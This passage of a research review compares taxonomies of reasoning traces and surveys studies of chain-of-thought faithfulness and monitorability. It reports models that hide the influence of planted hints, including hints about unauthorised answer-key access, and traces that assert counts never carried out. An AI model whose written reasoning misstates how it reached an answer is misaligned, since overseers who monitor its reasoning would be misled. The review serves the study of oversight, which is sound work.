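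People can also agree on labels from a different theory. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* argues that a reasoning trace resembles an argument among several people. The paper labels the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems for four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciliation. With the problem and trace length held fixed, R1's traces were 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers to them, and 21.3 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective.

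Much of this is the same text under other names. The table shows how three schemes would probably label similar passages.

| Passage | Gandhi and colleagues | *ReasoningFlow* | *Societies of Thought* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First, how large can x₇₆ be?", then the answer | Subgoal setting | Decompose, then execute | Question and answer |
| "Wait, that can't be right" | Verification | Reflection, with a "negative" link | Conflict of perspectives |
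| "That fails. Try another method" | Backtracking | Backtrack | Perspective shift |
| "The difference is at most 41/800" | No label | Infer, from two steps | No label |

A passage that splits a problem and then solves it can therefore count as decomposition in one study and as dialogue in another. The researchers also had a language model identify separate "voices" in each trace and their personalities. They tested this method on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the actual number (0.86). This shows that the method can separate speakers when there are several, but it can't show that a model's reasoning contains any, because a trace has no known speakers to check against.

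The steering experiment does not show which of the two descriptions is right either. Strengthening the feature for conversational surprise, which doubled accuracy on Countdown, increased all four conversational behaviours, but it also added about 5.8 verifications, 0.9 backtracks and 0.6 subgoals per trace. The researchers estimated that verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining together accounted for about 22% of the accuracy gain (an indirect effect of 0.066, compared with a direct effect of 0.228).

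They take the direct effect as evidence that conversation helps in its own right. But the direct effect also includes any influence the counts miss, and the subgoal counts are unreliable. The feature could equally be a general signal to reconsider that produces both kinds of label.

To choose between the descriptions, researchers would need an experiment that changes one set of behaviours and holds the other fixed. The researchers came closest when they trained small models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, all with right answers, before reinforcement learning on Countdown. After 40 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B scored 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues. But speakers who question each other also check and revise, while the monologue printed in the paper goes straight to the solution.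 In experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, priming with backtracking also helped Llama, even without dialogue. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many checks, changes of course and subgoals as the dialogues.

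## Whether the answer comes from the written steps

Traces that look like dialogue, monologue or decomposition all raise the question of whether the model gets its answer from what it has written. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) used a task simple enough for a reader to check every step. They showed models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were.

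They tried every length in turn, starting from one item, and scored each reply as exactly right or wrong. A model's counting capacity is the length τ that best divides its record into two stretches:

chance of an exact answer up to τ: p₁ > 1/2

chance of an exact answer beyond τ: p₂ < 1/2

Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy fell suddenly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity.

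A model could break a counting task into parts by counting groups of ten and adding them up. When Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Reasoning did help models count the w's in "waspbewwy", where each letter has its own place in a short word. By contrast, Dai and Fan argue that in a row of identical items, nothing connects a note such as "30 so far" to a particular item.

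### Counts that nobody carried out

Dai and Fan then classified, with a language model's help, all 697 traces in their sample that ended in a wrong answer and 305 that ended in a right answer near or above the model's capacity. In 434 of the wrong traces, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Of 80 right answers above capacity, 30 came with no actual count. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct.

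The last column of this table gives the labels that earlier taxonomies would probably assign to the wrong traces.

| What the wrong trace contained | Traces | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| A number named before any counting, then checks that agree with it | 57 | Verification |
| A description of a method, without the work | 47 | Planning or decomposition |
| A count of the model's own copy or numbered list, not of the row | 247 | Sub-reasoning |
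| Groups counted correctly except for the last, incomplete one | 95 | Decompose-and-combine |
| A correct rule, such as commas plus one, applied to a guessed number | 56 | Method reuse |
| Repeated recounts until the token limit | 140 | Verification |
| A result that never reached the final answer | 55 | No specific label |

Suppose a row has 47 items and the trace reads, "Four groups of ten make 40, and the last group has 6, so the total is 46." The text splits the row, gives partial results and combines them, so "decomposes the problem" is a fair label for it. The model may have counted the groups, or it may have started from a rough estimate of the total and divided that into tens. The label shows only that the model wrote sub-steps, so it leaves open whether the model carried them out. Checking this requires comparing each partial result with the question, as with the logic puzzle in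 which o1 never ruled out House 2.

The figure of 434 overstates how often an answer came from something other than the written steps, because it includes traces that the token limit cut short, some of which gave no number. Some providers also supply summaries instead of full traces, and a summary could omit a count that the full trace contained. Some of the 30 right answers without a count may have been lucky guesses, since wrong answers were often off by only a few items.

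### Planting a hint

Most problems don't allow such a direct check. Researchers can instead add something to the question that changes the answer, then see whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
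3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the trace acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases in which a hint influenced the answer where the model's written reasoning acknowledges that influence. Across 10,276 influenced cases, the rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint, but the number of parameters a model used per token explained little of the variation.

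| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

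The lowest rate may be an underestimate, because a model can change its answer by chance and then has no influence to report. A sixth hint, which only moved the target option to first place, produced 186 switches. If a similar number of the 650 cases in the first row were chance switches that the judge marked as unacknowledged, the rate among the remaining cases would be about 50%.

The design comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic. Young reports that it found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young himself found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, his looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

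The standard for faithfulness affects the measured rate even on identical traces. Young also used a method that first searches for keywords and sends only the remaining traces to a panel of language models. This method put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge's criterion is whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace can mention the professor and then give other grounds for the same option, and whether that counts as faithful depends on the definition.

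Keyword searches also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression. It could also reflect the prompt, which asked the model to select one option and so did little to elicit an explanation.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did this less often but were not entirely faithful.

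### What an unmentioned hint proves

A trace that omits the hint may still have helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated two routes by which a hint can act. Using traces that did not seem to mention the hint, they swapped the question and the trace independently and measured the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hinted question, original trace) − P(original question, original trace)

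indirect effect = P(original question, hinted trace) − P(original question, original trace)

For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the same trace raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving the hint out but using the trace written under its influence raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. Much of the hint's influence therefore passes through the trace, even though the trace never mentions the hint.

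With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model tested, it was above zero on one set. When tags supplied the answer instead, Qwen3-32B's indirect effect was negative, meaning that the traces it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

These results show that such traces contribute to the answer, but they give little reason to rely on a trace to learn why the model chose that answer. A trace gives reasons that lead to the answer but doesn't explain why the model found them. The judge that looked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, so some of the traces may have named it after all.

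Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and found that the chance of at least one trace mentioning the hint rose steeply with the number of samples. For one small model and the professor hint, it was close to 90% with 16 samples. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than false. But if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. They respond that the curves stayed nearly flat for other hints, but a much lower chance per trace would also produce a nearly flat curve.

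### Answering sub-questions in isolation

Decomposition could make traces more faithful by forcing the answer to pass through the written parts. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this more than a year before o1, on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. They compared three kinds of prompt:

- Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step.
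- Decomposition in one context: the model writes sub-questions and answers them in a single text.
- Factored decomposition: the model writes sub-questions, then answers each one in a separate context without seeing the original question. A final prompt combines the answers.

To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model breaks the question into subquestions about when each band formed. In the factored version, it answers "When was the band Paramore formed?" from a prompt that leaves out the original question.

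The researchers then inserted mistakes into the reasoning and measured how often the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the model never admitted following it. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
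| Accuracy lost to the user's suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Both kinds of decomposition made the answer depend more on the written steps. But when the model split the question in a single context, the user's suggestion misled it more often than under ordinary reasoning. Only the factored version, which answers each sub-question in a separate context, protected against the suggestion. This protection seems to come from isolating the sub-questions rather than from splitting the question, because a model can't adjust a sub-answer to fit a suggestion it hasn't seen. MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, isolated its steps in a similar way.

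Answering sub-questions in isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Sometimes a sub-question made no sense without its context, and the model kept repeating it without getting an answer. Greater sensitivity to mistakes also has a drawback, because a model that relies on its steps will follow wrong ones too.

The evidence on reasoning models is less direct. Young cites a test in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints much more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the test did not vary decomposition. Reasoning models usually write the whole trace in one context, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that reasoning in one context did not protect a model from the influence of a suggested answer. Liang and colleagues also found that training a model to divide problems doesn't guarantee that it uses the parts.

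### Tasks that require written steps

There is a good argument that a model's answer must sometimes depend on its written steps. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it answers. Each intermediate result it writes allows another pass through those layers. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out steps, it must be doing some of the computation through those steps.

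Dai and Fan, for example, tested object tracking by describing a series of swaps among four objects and asking where the objects ended up. Unlike a count of identical items, the position after each swap can be written in the trace next to the swap that produced it. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow a longer series of swaps, with a median improvement of 4.6 times. In gemma-4-26b, Dai and Fan also replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a different series, without changing the text. When the model answered immediately, this shifted many of its answers towards the other series. When it could reason first, it reread the swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

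The argument applies only if the model needs the steps to reach its answer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) recommend testing this before interpreting the steps. They cut the reasoning short in small models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers with no reasoning steps as with all of them.

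Models trained to write their steps in words still needed about half or more of those steps on these puzzles. Yet a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to answer immediately scored 99.8% on one set of the puzzles, and the version that wrote its steps scored 99.6%. A model can therefore depend on written steps for a task that doesn't require them. But on arithmetic problems, writing steps raised the same model's accuracy from 30.1% to 59.4%.

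Fewer tasks now require written reasoning, too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares two OpenAI models that had to answer without it. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, was tested in September 2026.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of references | 63% | 100% |
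| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The comparison slightly favours GPT-6 Astra, which received a special instruction to answer from immediate recall. The researchers estimate that, without writing out steps, Astra solves half of the problems that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. For GPT-5.5, the equivalent figure is 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra is rough because it assumes a score of zero on ten hypothetical sets of longer problems. Without that assumption, the fitted figure is 2.5 hours.

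GPT-6 Astra can answer most GPQA questions without a written decomposition, so when it writes one, it may well be unnecessary. The earlier studies of GPQA traces used weaker models, for which the written steps probably mattered more.

Even if a model needs its written steps to answer correctly, it may not be using their content. When GPT-6 Astra answered competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt as filler raised its score by 12.4 points. The numbers have nothing to do with the problems, so the extra tokens apparently gave the model more room to compute. Not all models benefit from filler; placeholder text made no difference for Llama on Countdown.

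### Three readings of a taxonomy

How much these results matter depends on what researchers use a taxonomy for. One use is to describe text. A descriptive claim, such as that 40% of a model's traces contain decomposition, needs full traces, clear definitions and labellers who agree. The counting traces don't undermine such a claim, but researchers must decide whether the definition of decomposition requires the model to solve the parts or only to announce a split.

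Researchers can also use the labels to predict which answers are right. For that they need right and wrong traces from the same model on the same questions, and then a test on new questions. The labels could predict errors even if the written steps did not produce the answer. For example, a model might choose an answer first and write its reasons afterwards, but write them differently when its confidence is low.

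A much stronger claim is that a label such as "decomposition" describes something the model did to reach its answer. To test this, researchers have to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes as the label implies.

In the AIME problem about a hundred ordered numbers, the trace adds 1/50 and 1/32 to get 41/800, and the answer is 841. If someone changes 1/50 to 1/40 and the model combines the written parts, it should get 9/160 and answer 169. If it still answers 841, it may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake, since 25 numbers of 1/40 add up to more than 1/2. Making the model answer immediately, without reworking the problem in writing, would help distinguish these two cases. Rewriting 1/50 as 0.02 should not change the answer.

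Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match tests of this kind to three ways in which a trace can mislead:

| How the trace misleads | Test |
|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer it has already settled on | Plant a hint and see whether the trace acknowledges it |
| The model needs the tokens, but their meaning doesn't reflect its computation | Remove or alter steps and see whether performance falls as expected |
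| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the trace and see whether performance falls |

No single test detects all three problems, so Davies and Bearman want developers to report results for each. Even if a trace passes every test, its labelled structure may not match the model's internal computation, as in *ReasoningFlow*.
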